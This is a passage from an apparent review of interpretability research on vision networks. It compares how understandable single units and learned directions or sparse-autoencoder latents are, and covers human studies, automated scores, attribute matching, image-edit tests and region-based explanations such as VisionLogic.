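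They asked people to find the odd one out among five crops, where guessing gives 20%. Laypeople were right 61% of the time for the original directions and 67% for the finer ones. Machine learning experts scored 70% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. For most directions, people could therefore see what the crops had in common, but the test did not include single units for comparison.

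### Pairing each unit with a direction

To make the comparison fair, Colin and colleagues derived each direction from a unit. In ResNet50 they used 80 units from 43 layers, close to the selection in an earlier study. For each unit, they:

1. Found the 300 photographs that activated it most strongly.
2. Learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those photographs.
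3. Selected the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.
4. Ranked photographs by how strongly they activated this direction and used the ranking to build the trials.

If the unit responds to both cats and cars, the dictionary should contain a direction for each, and the third step selects the one that is more common in the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.

Colin and colleagues considered two other ways to select the direction. A random choice might pick one that captures only noise, which would bias the comparison against the dictionary. Choosing the direction that mattered most to the classifier's decisions would favor the dictionary, because the units had not been selected by importance.

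Their own rule still favours the dictionary somewhat, because participants saw only the most common of ten directions, and the other nine may be harder to understand. An explanation of a real decision must include any of those nine that contributed to the score. The experiments therefore compare a typical unit with the main pattern in the photographs that activate it most strongly, which is an easier test for the dictionary than comparing the unit with a typical direction.

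### Recognising the animal instead of the feature

A weakness of the first experiment was that participants could pass a trial without knowing what the unit detected. *Local vs distributed representations* gives the example of a ResNet50 unit whose contrasting photographs showed monkeys. One of the two new photographs also showed monkeys, so participants could rule it out. Similarly, a unit for fish scales will be most active on fish and least active on, say, dogs, so anyone who can tell a fish from a dog will pass.

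This is a semantic confound, because people can work out the answer from the categories of the objects. It matters for whether features match human concepts, since a person could score 100% on the fish-scale unit and still believe that it detects fins.

The second experiment tried to remove the confound by choosing contrasting photographs with the same mix of ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones. Colin and colleagues searched for ten such photographs among the 400 that activated the feature least. If there weren't enough, they accepted broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that a macaque could be matched with another kind of monkey. They went up at most three levels in WordNet and excluded a feature if they still couldn't find ten photographs.

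A third experiment repeated the comparison on VGG16. (In the 2024 version, the third experiment instead added artificial pictures to the photographs, and learned directions also did better than neurons.) The differences in the table are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Learned directions | Single units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 |
| 2. ResNet50, categories matched | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 |
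| 3. VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 |

These differences look small partly because guessing gives 50%. If people either see the pattern or guess, a score of 78.8% for units means that they saw it in 57.6% of trials and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 42.4%. The same calculation gives 67% for learned directions. In the second experiment, the figures are about 52% for units and 70% for directions. Under this assumption, people still failed to see a pattern in roughly a third of the trials with learned directions.

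The difference nearly doubled when the categories were matched, which suggests that the confound had favoured the units. But the 2024 analysis found no statistically significant change between the first two experiments, so the increase may be due to chance. The matching was also incomplete because many trials needed the broader categories, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that participants could still solve some trials by recognising the animal.

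The advantage of learned directions grew in deeper layers. In ResNet50's last group of layers, scores for units fell sharply once the categories were matched. Units near the output tend to respond to whole classes, so category was a stronger clue there than in the early layers. Explanations usually start from these deeper layers because their features are the easiest to connect to a decision, so the choice between units and directions matters most there.

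### Whether the clearer features matter to the classifier

A direction could be easy to understand and still play no part in the classifier's decisions. Colin and colleagues checked this by setting a feature's activation to zero and measuring the average drop in the class score over the 300 photographs that activated the feature most strongly. In the 2026 version, units and learned directions mattered about equally, so the directions were easier to understand without being less important to the classifier.

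The 2024 version made the stronger claim that ResNet50 relied significantly more on the learned directions. The later result gives less reason to prefer directions for their faithfulness. As with VGG-16's snow unit, neither result shows that a feature matters because of what people see in it.

### Why larger networks did not look clearer

The two networks seem about equally easy to understand when judged by their units. VGG16's units scored 77.1%, and ResNet50's scored 78.8% and 76.2%. ResNet50 scored higher on learned directions, with 83.5% and 85.1% against VGG16's 81.5%.

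Colin and colleagues relate this to axis alignment, a measure of how closely the learned directions line up with single units. A direction is fully aligned if all its weight is on one unit, and barely aligned if its weight is spread evenly over hundreds. The score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. ResNet50 seems to spread its patterns over more units, so looking at one unit at a time misses more of what people could understand.

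This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two networks and a difference of 0.05. Low alignment also doesn't prove superposition, for the same reason that a polysemantic unit doesn't.

If the explanation holds more widely, it may help account for a puzzling result from 2023. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave the same task to more than 1,900 people, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. When the examples were photographs, people scored around 80% on units from all nine networks, and they did worse on two of the newest designs than on the oldest. This is puzzling because a larger network has more units to devote to separate features, so one might expect its units to be clearer.

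Zimmermann and colleagues state that they assumed features line up with single units. If newer networks spread their features across more units, they could have become clearer in ways that a test of single units can't detect. The task also doesn't measure how specific a unit is. A unit for all cars and a unit for taxis could both score 100%, so the specialisation that Cammarata found in larger networks would not raise the scores.

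The researchers also made the task harder by taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's or direction's activation range, such as the 99th or 95th percentile, while keeping the examples the same. Scores for both units and directions fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With artificial pictures as examples, they fell almost to chance.

Colin and colleagues drew each unit's strongly activating photographs from the top 150 (0.3%) of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so the scores measure features at their clearest. We don't know whether learned directions keep their advantage at the moderate activations that contribute to most decisions.

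### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing people is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their answers automatically. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored each feature by how similar its five most activating pictures are to one another. A program based on the same kind of similarity agreed reasonably well with people in ResNet50's early layers but not in later ones.

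Klindt and colleagues therefore compared units and directions only in an early layer, using a ResNet50 trained on small pictures. They found directions by sorting the activations into 256 clusters, matching the number of units. These directions scored higher than the units and higher than directions from non-negative matrix factorisation or a sparse autoencoder. The comparison favours clustering, which groups pictures with similar activations and so tends to produce directions whose top pictures look alike. But it suggests that CRAFT's directions may not be the clearest available.

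Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, also found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, were significantly easier to interpret than its units. The advantage over units thus doesn't depend on one method of learning directions.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced a more accurate program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of pictures as people do. For each new photograph, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the contrasting ones. The larger the gap between the two photographs' results, the more likely a correct choice is. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average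 of these probabilities over 20 trials.

The score correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that random variation in the human answers would allow. The researchers also used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, and tests with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

The program predicts which units people will find easy, even though it has no names for concepts and only compares how pictures look. People could be doing much the same, so they may score 85% because the photographs look alike, without working out which shared property activates the feature. In Hamidi-Haines and colleagues' study, people who sorted bird pictures into similar groups still often gave those groups different names.

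The program made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), shows the same pattern within a single ResNet50. Its units became much more interpretable during the first pass through the training pictures, then steadily less so as accuracy continued to improve. Because the program measured only units, the decline could mean that the network's features became harder to understand or that they became less aligned with single units. Scoring learned directions at each stage of training could distinguish these explanations.

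### Finding the feature in a new photograph

A stricter test is to ask people where a feature is. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), Colin, Oliver and Serre showed 228 people examples of a feature, with maps of the regions that mattered, and asked them to click on the same feature in a new photograph. Someone who knows only that the feature has something to do with fish would still have to choose between the scales, the fins and the water.

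The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Average scores ranged from 71% to 86%, where a click on a region of average importance scores 50%. People could therefore usually find the features. The experiment did not include single units, so it can't show whether learned directions keep their advantage over them in this harder task.

Neither task tests whether a concept belongs to only one feature, so even a perfect score would leave part of the one-to-one question open. To test this, researchers need to check every feature against every label in a set of photographs with labelled concepts.

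## Matching sparse autoencoder features to annotated birds and scenes

Klotz and colleagues ran a check of this kind in June 2026, using four types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) in six sizes. They compared the latents with human labels for two collections of photographs: CUB, the bird collection from the naming study, this time with its 312 attribute labels, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. For both, they used only whether something is in a photograph, not where it is.

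### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a picture

The SAEs worked on the output of two vision models. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, and DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. Each model turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the whole picture. The SAE converts the embedding x into latent activations z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = σ(Wₑᵀ(x − b))

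x̂ = W_dᵀz + b

The encoder weights Wₑ determine how strongly each latent responds to the embedding, b is a fixed offset, and σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder weights W_d contain one direction per latent. The decoder combines these directions as CRAFT's dictionary does, then adds b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the number of active latents small.

In the earlier example, where two units represent cats, cars and dogs, the three readings correspond to z and the three patterns correspond to the decoder's directions.

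The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

- TopK keeps the 32 highest activations for each picture and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 over a batch of pictures, so a complicated scene can use more than a plain one.
- Matryoshka contains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to rebuild the embedding by itself.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

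The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 latents. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more latents than the embedding has numbers. DINOv2's embeddings have 384 numbers, so only its dictionaries with at least 512 latents were overcomplete.

### Splitting, absorption and composition

Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding embeddings from few latents, not for finding concepts that people would name. Researchers have identified three common ways latents depart from human concepts. In feature splitting, several latents divide one concept among them. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to respond to some examples because a more specific latent responds to them instead. In feature composition, one latent combines concepts that tend to occur together.

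Here is an invented example of each, with its effect on how well one latent matches the concept:

| Problem | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Four latents for "striped" each cover a different quarter of the striped birds | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Absorption | The latent for "bird" misses penguins, which are 10% of the birds | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Composition | A latent for "surfboard" also responds to waves, and only 40% of its pictures contain a surfboard | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 |

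Absorption happens because each active latent counts toward a limit. If the direction for "penguin" already includes what penguins share with other birds, the "bird" latent can stay inactive on penguins and leave room for another latent. This barely lowers F1, but the "bird" latent's inactivity on a penguin would badly mislead someone who had checked it on sparrows and gulls.

Representing an attribute with a combination of latents can be reasonable. Klotz and colleagues point out that the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share one latent for yellow, with other latents specifying the body part. This stores the three attributes efficiently, but none of them has its own latent.

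### From one latent to a group

The simplest matching method calculates every latent's F1 score for an attribute and picks the latent with the highest score. Klotz and colleagues call this one-to-one matching, although the same latent can be the best match for several attributes.

Their alternative, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds a group of latents for each attribute:

1. List the pictures that have the attribute.
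2. Find the latent that best matches this list and add it to the group. The group counts as active on a picture if at least one of its latents is.
3. If this doesn't improve the group's F1 for the attribute, drop the latent and stop.
4. Otherwise, cross the pictures that the latent covers off the list and return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

Suppose an attribute is present in images 1–6, latent A is active on 1–4 and latent B on 5–7.

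| | Active on | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 5–7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 1–7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |

Crossing off the covered images keeps the method from choosing latents that repeat one another. For example, a latent C that is active on images 1–4 and 8 has an F1 of 0.73, so a method that took the two best latents would choose A and C. Together they still miss images 5 and 6, and C's false alarm on image 8 lowers the F1 to 0.73. After A has covered images 1–4, only 5 and 6 remain on the list, and B matches these much better than C does.

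The difference is large in practice. With groups of ten latents from Matryoshka SAEs trained on COCO, taking the ten best individual latents gave scores of 0.08 for a dictionary of 256 and 0.16 for one of 2,048. The sequential method gave 0.34 and 0.40. (These scores are F1 values after subtracting the chance baseline described below.)

A latent's false alarms matter more in a group than its misses, because other latents can cover the misses but nothing can remove a false alarm. The researchers therefore recommend choosing latents by F₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

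F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4 has an F1 of 0.57, while one with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 has an F1 of 0.67. F₀.₅ reverses the order, giving the first latent 0.77 and the second 0.56.

When groups could have up to 20 latents, half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. The main experiments limited groups to three latents because average scores hardly improved with larger groups.

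The method suits splitting but not every kind of many-to-one match. In the earlier example of "striped belly", joining the latents for stripes and for the belly region with OR produces a group that is active on every visible belly and every striped wing. This attribute needs AND, which requires both latents to be active. (One formula in Klotz and colleagues' paper prints AND, but the algorithm uses OR.) The paper's scores may therefore underestimate how well groups of latents can represent such attributes.

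### Matches that arise by luck

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches the labels by chance. Suppose each latent has a probability of one half of being active on each of eight pictures. A given latent then matches the labels on all eight with a probability of 1/256. The chance of at least one perfect match is 39% among 128 such latents and nearly 100% among 4,096.

To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an SAE of the same size with random, untrained weights gets with the same matching method. This baseline rose steadily with dictionary size for both models and both collections, so uncorrected scores would have made large dictionaries look better than they were.

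Klotz and colleagues also used untrained SAEs to check other measures of interpretability. Their own matching score dropped clearly when random weights replaced trained ones. The existing MonoSemanticity score, which is based on how similar a latent's activating pictures are to each other, hardly changed. A measure of whether similar pictures stay similar after the conversion was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the MonoSemanticity score, because it was designed for individual latents and they averaged it over a whole dictionary.

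Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also found that measures without human labels can be misleading. All 27 of their SAEs rebuilt embeddings well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation. A language model wrote a description of each latent, based on captions of image patches, and used it to predict the latent's activations on other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and SAEs that did well on this test did not reliably do well on the MonoSemanticity score. The captions lose visual detail, which may explain some of the low correlations. In a small check with 16 people and two latents, people and the language model predicted well on roughly the same pictures, but the estimate of this agreement was very imprecise.

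### Changing one thing in a picture

A latent can match a label only because of the background. For example, a latent for open water might match "webbed feet". To catch such latents, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They used an image generator to edit bird photographs, for example by turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They took the species and attributes from SUB, a benchmark of synthetic birds for testing concept-based classifiers. For COCO, they only removed objects, because adding a car to a kitchen, for instance, would produce an implausible picture.

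The final sets had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. People checked every scene pair but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged as doubtful. When reviewers blindly checked 150 bird pairs that the classifier had not flagged, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly one in ten of the unchecked bird pairs may be faulty.

The researchers then measured whether the groups of latents switched on and off as they should. They called the result the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore:

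TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the activity of the group for the attribute that the edit added, counting an active group as 1 and an inactive one as 0. Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that the edit removed. Suppose ten edits turn plain bellies into striped ones. If the "striped" group switches on in six pairs and off in one, Δ_add is 0.5. If the "plain" group switches off in four pairs and never on, Δ_rem is −0.4. The score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits add nothing.

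A latent that responds to water should fail this test, because the water stays in the picture when the feet change. But the test misses a group with separate latents for stripes and the belly region, because the belly keeps the group active when the stripes disappear.

### Larger dictionaries match better but respond worse

Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents did in all four types of SAE, for both models and both collections. With DINOv2, single latents matched the bird attributes poorly at every dictionary size, so groups had an especially large advantage.

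Even the groups scored well below a supervised probe, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers fitted to the labels of one attribute. The embedding therefore contains more information about the attributes than the latents isolate, but, as with Fong and Vedaldi's combinations of units, this doesn't show that a classifier would use it. The latents are also at a disadvantage because the SAE was trained without the labels, and matching uses only whether each latent is active.

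The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. The results for CLIP were as follows:

| Type | Best match on birds | Response to edited birds | Response to edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 latents | Best in small dictionaries, then falls sharply | Falls above about 1,024 latents |
| BatchTopK | 512 latents | Rises and falls with the match | Falls above about 1,024 latents |
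| Matryoshka | 256 latents | Rises and falls with the match | Best at 2,048 latents, but lower overall than the other types |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 latents | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 latents |

The TopK results for birds show why the edited pictures were necessary. The dictionary with 2,048 latents had the best matching score, but its groups responded much less reliably to real changes than those of smaller dictionaries. A better match did not predict a better response for scenes either. Across SAEs, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents.

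Klotz and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of moderate size offer the best compromise, but this advice is less certain for models other than CLIP. With DINOv2, the decline at large dictionary sizes was milder, and Matryoshka autoencoders responded best to edited birds at the largest sizes.

Part of the decline may also come from limited training data. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and large BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries rebuilt new bird pictures worse than smaller ones did, which suggests that the large ones had fitted details of the training set. But this can't explain the COCO results, where larger dictionaries rebuilt new pictures better and most dictionary types still responded worse to edits.

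A good response is also useful only if unrelated latents don't change. When an edit changed one attribute, the groups for untouched attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers describe this drift as low, but it would still be a problem in an explanation. At 21%, an edit that left 40 other attributes unchanged would alter about eight of their groups. Some of these changes are unavoidable when attributes share a latent, and others may come from faulty edits.

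### Concepts that nobody labelled

As in Network Dissection, the study can match latents only to labelled concepts. A latent that responds perfectly to tangled branches has no match if nobody labelled branches. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual patterns that are important for the model.

Some apparent mismatches were errors in the labels or differences in detail. One group matched to "striped breast" responded to birds with striped breasts, but some of them were mislabelled. Another, matched to "orange upperparts", responded mostly to birds that were orange underneath, so "orange" would have been a better match. Other mismatches were real. A latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. Purple underparts are very rare in CUB, and none of the four pictures that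 most strongly activated the group matched to "purple underparts" showed them.

Another approach uses the labels while training the SAE. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training does not prevent a concept from being split, mixed with others or left out. Its SAE learns which image classes each latent belongs to while it learns to rebuild embeddings. The total number of these associations is limited, but a latent can still belong to several classes. Training rewards the SAE when the latents active on a picture belong to that picture's class.

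Using labels in training makes the latents easier to find and edit. But because the labels helped create the match, a latent that matches "Siamese cat" is weak evidence that the original model represented Siamese cats separately. The method also assigns latents to whole classes, so one assigned to "Siamese cat" could still stand for blue eyes or dark ears.

### Concepts as sets of pictures

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation of many-to-many matches in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as the set of examples it applies to. A latent also defines a set, the examples that activate it. People and SAEs divide the same pictures differently, so there is little reason to expect each human set to contain the same pictures as one latent's set.

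In their example, three latents are active on all tigers, and one of the three is also active on all cars. Starting from the concept "tiger" leads to three latents, but starting from the shared latent leads to both tigers and cars. The two directions also gave different answers in the bird study, where the researchers had to measure purity twice.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three grades of learning a concept, each stricter than the last:

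- Detection requires a latent or group to be active on all examples of the concept, apart from a negligible share. It may also be active on other things.
- Separation requires it to be active on all examples of the concept and on nothing else in the data.
- Approximation also counts errors on possible inputs outside the data, and requires the total error to stay below a chosen limit.

A latent that responds to both tigers and cars detects tigers. In a collection of zoo photographs without cars, it could also separate tigers from everything else and reach an F1 of 1. Only approximation would reveal the problem, because it covers inputs that the collection lacks. A perfect F1 therefore shows separation at most, and a latent with that score may still respond to something unexpected in a new photograph.

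The theory also shows when a concept needs several latents. In an SAE without competition between latents, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of embeddings. Suppose one direction in this space represents the size of a bird. One latent can respond to everything larger than a sparrow and another to everything smaller than a goose, but no single latent can respond only to medium-sized birds. Each of these two latents responds to many birds that aren't medium-sized, but both are active exactly when the bird is medium-sized.

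Zhang and colleagues call a group of this kind a unit, in a different sense from a unit of a network, and join its latents with AND. Let C be the embeddings of the concept's examples and D those of everything else in the data. Conv(C) is the convex hull of C, the smallest region that contains all of C and every straight line between its points. Leaving aside points exactly on a boundary, the conditions for separation are:

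- One latent is enough if Conv(C) and Conv(D) do not overlap.
- A group joined with AND is enough if Conv(C) contains no point of D.

Medium-sized birds fail the first condition, because they lie between small and large ones, but pass the second. The concept "small or large birds" fails both, because medium-sized birds lie inside its convex hull. No AND group can represent this concept, however many latents it has, but an OR group can, with one latent for small birds and another for large ones. Klotz and colleagues' groups therefore cover different cases from Zhang and colleagues' groups. A method that allowed both AND and OR, as Mu and Andreas's labels for units did, could cover more.

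Groups also let a dictionary represent more concepts than it has latents. If each concept needs its own latent, ten latents can represent at most ten concepts. Allowing pairs adds 45 combinations, for a total of 55. This is an upper limit, because some pairs may never be active together and others may pick out the same pictures.

In an experiment with artificial data, the best single latent for a cluster surrounded by other clusters had an F1 of 0.41, while a group of seven latents reached 0.89. For photographs, the researchers used DINOv3 embeddings of images from ten ImageNet classes. The F1 for "tench", a fish, rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five.

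These figures come from SAEs whose latents don't compete. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if it is among the strongest for that picture, so the other latents help determine which inputs activate it. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts, ten from photographs and five from written reviews, and for 12 of them a single TopK latent gave the best result of all. These matches depend on the other latents in the dictionary, even though they look one-to-one.

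An explanation can also find the right group of latents for one concept and then give the group another concept's name. In another experiment with artificial data, the researchers found a group for each concept and then checked which concept the group matched best. When the group also covered the whole of some other concept, the best match differed from the original concept at least 80% of the time.

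The theory describes which groups could exist if the latents' boundaries were chosen freely, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. It also treats polysemanticity as relative to the list of human concepts. On this view, the unit that Cammarata interprets as a V-shape detector has a definite set of pictures and looks polysemantic only if the list contains "cat" and "car" but not "V shape".

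### Concepts with more than one dimension

The set-based theory treats a latent as either active or inactive, but many visual concepts vary continuously, such as the orientation of a curve or the direction of light. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE has trouble with such concepts because it gives each latent a single direction. The activations for a continuous concept form a curved line or surface, which they call a manifold.

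An SAE can represent a manifold with a small set of latents that are all active for every value of the concept, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each cover a limited range of values. In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found an inefficient mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Many overlapping latents are active at once, and few have a clear role. Their evidence comes from artificial data and from a language model in which the days of the week formed a loop and colours formed a curved surface.

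Tiling is a simple explanation for feature splitting. If twelve latents each respond to curves in a different 30-degree range of orientations, each has a precision of 1 for "curve" but a recall of only 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15. Dividing the circle at other angles would work just as well, which may be one reason two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different latents.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) develops dictionaries that assign a block of several directions to each concept. The dictionary rebuilds a network activation from a few active blocks, each of which can use all of its directions. The norm of a block's activations, ‖z‖, shows how strongly the concept is present, and the individual values show which variety of the concept it is.

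A block with two directions can represent a curve of strength r at angle θ as (r cos θ, r sin θ). A curve of strength 2 then has the values (1.73, 1) at 30 degrees and (−1.73, −1) at 210 degrees. Both pairs have length 2, so the block responds equally strongly at either angle. An ordinary latent that followed only the first direction would have an activation of 1.73 at 30 degrees and zero at 210 degrees.

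The researchers tested this on InceptionV1's curve detectors. Individual units and SAE latents each responded to a narrow range of angles, but a single block responded to curves at every angle. In DINOv3, they gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many the blocks used. The average levelled off at about three, and most averages were between two and four. If this is typical of vision models, a latent with one direction will often capture only part of a concept.

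One of the DINOv3 blocks represented the amount of light falling on an object. Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. The length of the block's activations followed the true brightness at every height of the sun and for every object. The researchers controlled the lighting exactly, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary photographs, where brightness changes along with the scene.

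The best block for detecting an ImageNet class also had a higher average F1 than the best latent of a comparable SAE, and the advantage grew with the number of dimensions. But the block uses several directions and the latent only one. Klotz and colleagues' results suggest that a group of latents would also have beaten a single latent, so a fairer test would compare blocks with groups of latents of the same size.

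Using blocks still leaves open how finely to divide concepts. One DINOv3 block covers a rabbit's face, with the nose and eyes at different positions inside it. The block may match "rabbit face" one-to-one, but "nose" and "eye" still share it. If a class score were a weighted sum of the activations, the contributions of the block's directions would add up to a single number for the face. Measuring the nose's contribution would require dividing the block again.

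## Keeping the features and testing what they stand for

A feature that doesn't match any human concept one-to-one can still be part of an explanation if someone checks what it responds to in the picture being explained. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by blurring parts of the picture until the feature switches off. The simpler approach is to label each unit once and use that label for every picture.

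### One permanent label per unit

*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021) takes the simpler approach of feeding the units of every layer, not only the last, directly into the weighted sum for each class, so even an early unit has its own weight for each class. The network has to be trained from scratch in this form, but this did not make it less accurate overall. On ten types of scene, the NeuroView version of the VGG11 network was right 94.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary version.

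The researchers labelled the units with Network Dissection. For each class, they then added up the weights of all the units with the same label. "Chequered" had the highest total for ballrooms and "sky" the lowest. For barns, "sky" had the highest total and "grid" the lowest.

These totals leave out the units' activations, so they describe a class rather than the decision on a particular image. They would be the same for a ballroom with a plain wooden floor as for one with a chequered floor. They also carry over any errors in the Network Dissection labels.

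Barberan and colleagues tested the network by removing one colour at a time from the pictures. Accuracy on barns fell from 94% to 77% without blue and to 17% without green. If the network relied on blue sky to recognise barns, removing blue should have done the most damage. The result doesn't disprove the "sky" label, because removing a colour also changes the grass and the barn. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers need to change one part of the picture and measure how that unit responds.

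### From a prediction to a region

VisionLogic works on a classifier that is already trained, and uses only the features that feed directly into the class scores. It has three stages:

1. **Select a few features.** Sort the features by their contribution to the predicted class. Add them one at a time to the scores of all classes, and stop as soon as the predicted class is ahead.
2. **Turn each one into a predicate**, a statement that is either true or false of a picture. Here the statement is that the feature's activation reaches a threshold.
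3. **Find a region for each predicate.** Blur part of the picture and run the classifier again. Accept the region if the predicate switches off.

Here is an invented example of the first stage, for a picture that the classifier calls a fox:

| Feature added | Contribution to "fox" | Contribution to "dog" | Total for "fox" | Total for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
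| C | 1 | 2 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Feature A makes the largest contribution to "fox", but it contributes even more to "dog". Adding B puts "fox" ahead, so the procedure selects A and B and leaves out C.

In the second stage, each feature has a separate threshold for each class, based on the training pictures of that class that the network classified correctly. The threshold is the feature's lowest activation among those pictures for which the first stage selected it. If the first stage selected B for three fox pictures, with activations of 1.5, 2.2 and 3, B's threshold for foxes is 1.5. Some networks also have negative activations, which the researchers treat as separate features.

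In the third stage, a method called Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the areas that seem to raise the feature's activation. The procedure first tests a region made of boxes around the areas with at least 60% of the map's highest value. If blurring this region doesn't switch the predicate off, the procedure lowers the cut-off in small steps to 10%, which usually makes the region larger. If that fails, it tries again with a second type of heat map. If no region passes, the feature is not assigned one.

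In the bird study, people named features from maps that may have been wrong, and the procedure had no step that would have caught the mistake. VisionLogic uses the maps only to suggest regions, which it then tests, so a bad map leads to a region that fails the test or is larger than it needs to be.

### A squirrel's tail and paws

One of the paper's photographs shows a squirrel. Feature 1916 of ResNet-50 was selected and active for this picture, and the region that passed the test contains the squirrel's tail and paws. The explanation is therefore that feature 1916 helped produce the prediction and depended on something in this region.

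Suppose the feature's threshold is 1.5, its activation is 2 and its weight for the class is 3, so it contributes 6 points. If blurring the region lowers the activation to 1.2, the predicate switches off and the contribution falls to 3.6. By this measure, the region accounts for 2.4 of the feature's 6 points. VisionLogic uses only the fact that the predicate switched off, but the size of the drop would be useful in an explanation.

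The test blurred the tail and paws together, so it doesn't show whether the feature needs one or both. In an earlier version of the paper, feature 1916 switched off when the researchers moved the tail to another place in a picture, so "squirrel's tail" is at best an incomplete name for it. A feature for fox ears, number 170, stayed active when they moved the ears.

The published pictures also make the regions look more precise than they are. A separate program outlines the foreground, and a coloured overlay marks only the foreground inside the boxes, but the test blurred the whole boxes, including any background. Geng and colleagues did not repeat the test on the coloured areas alone, because an object's outline or surroundings may also matter.

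### How many features a prediction needs

Geng and colleagues applied the first two stages to four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and two vision transformers (ViT and Swin).

| Network | Features available | Median active per picture | Median selected per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 7 | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 9 | 4 |
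| Swin-T | 768 | 15 | 7 |

A feature counts as active here only if the procedure had selected it for at least one training picture of the class. The medians were the same for 50,000 new pictures, so they don't depend on the pictures used to set the thresholds.

A list of one to seven features is easy to read, but the lists are short partly because the selected features only have to put the right class ahead. Suppose the score is 20 and the top feature contributes 3. If that feature gives every other class less than 3, the selection stops there, and the explanation omits the other 17 points. A median of one for ResNet-50 therefore means that one feature is often enough to pick out the class. It doesn't show that the network relied on only one feature. The bird study used a stricter rule, requiring 90% of the positive contributions. Both rules leave out evidence against the predicted class.

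Many features were often active but rarely selected. In one ImageNet class, a ViT feature was active in 78.1% of the training pictures and selected in 10.0%. In another class, a ConvNeXt feature was active in 93.0% and selected in 9.3%. Listing every active feature would therefore make an explanation longer than it needs to be to reproduce the prediction, though the unselected features may still have added to the score. The way the thresholds are set also widens the gap, because a single training picture with an unusually low activation lowers the threshold for its whole class, so the feature counts as active more often.

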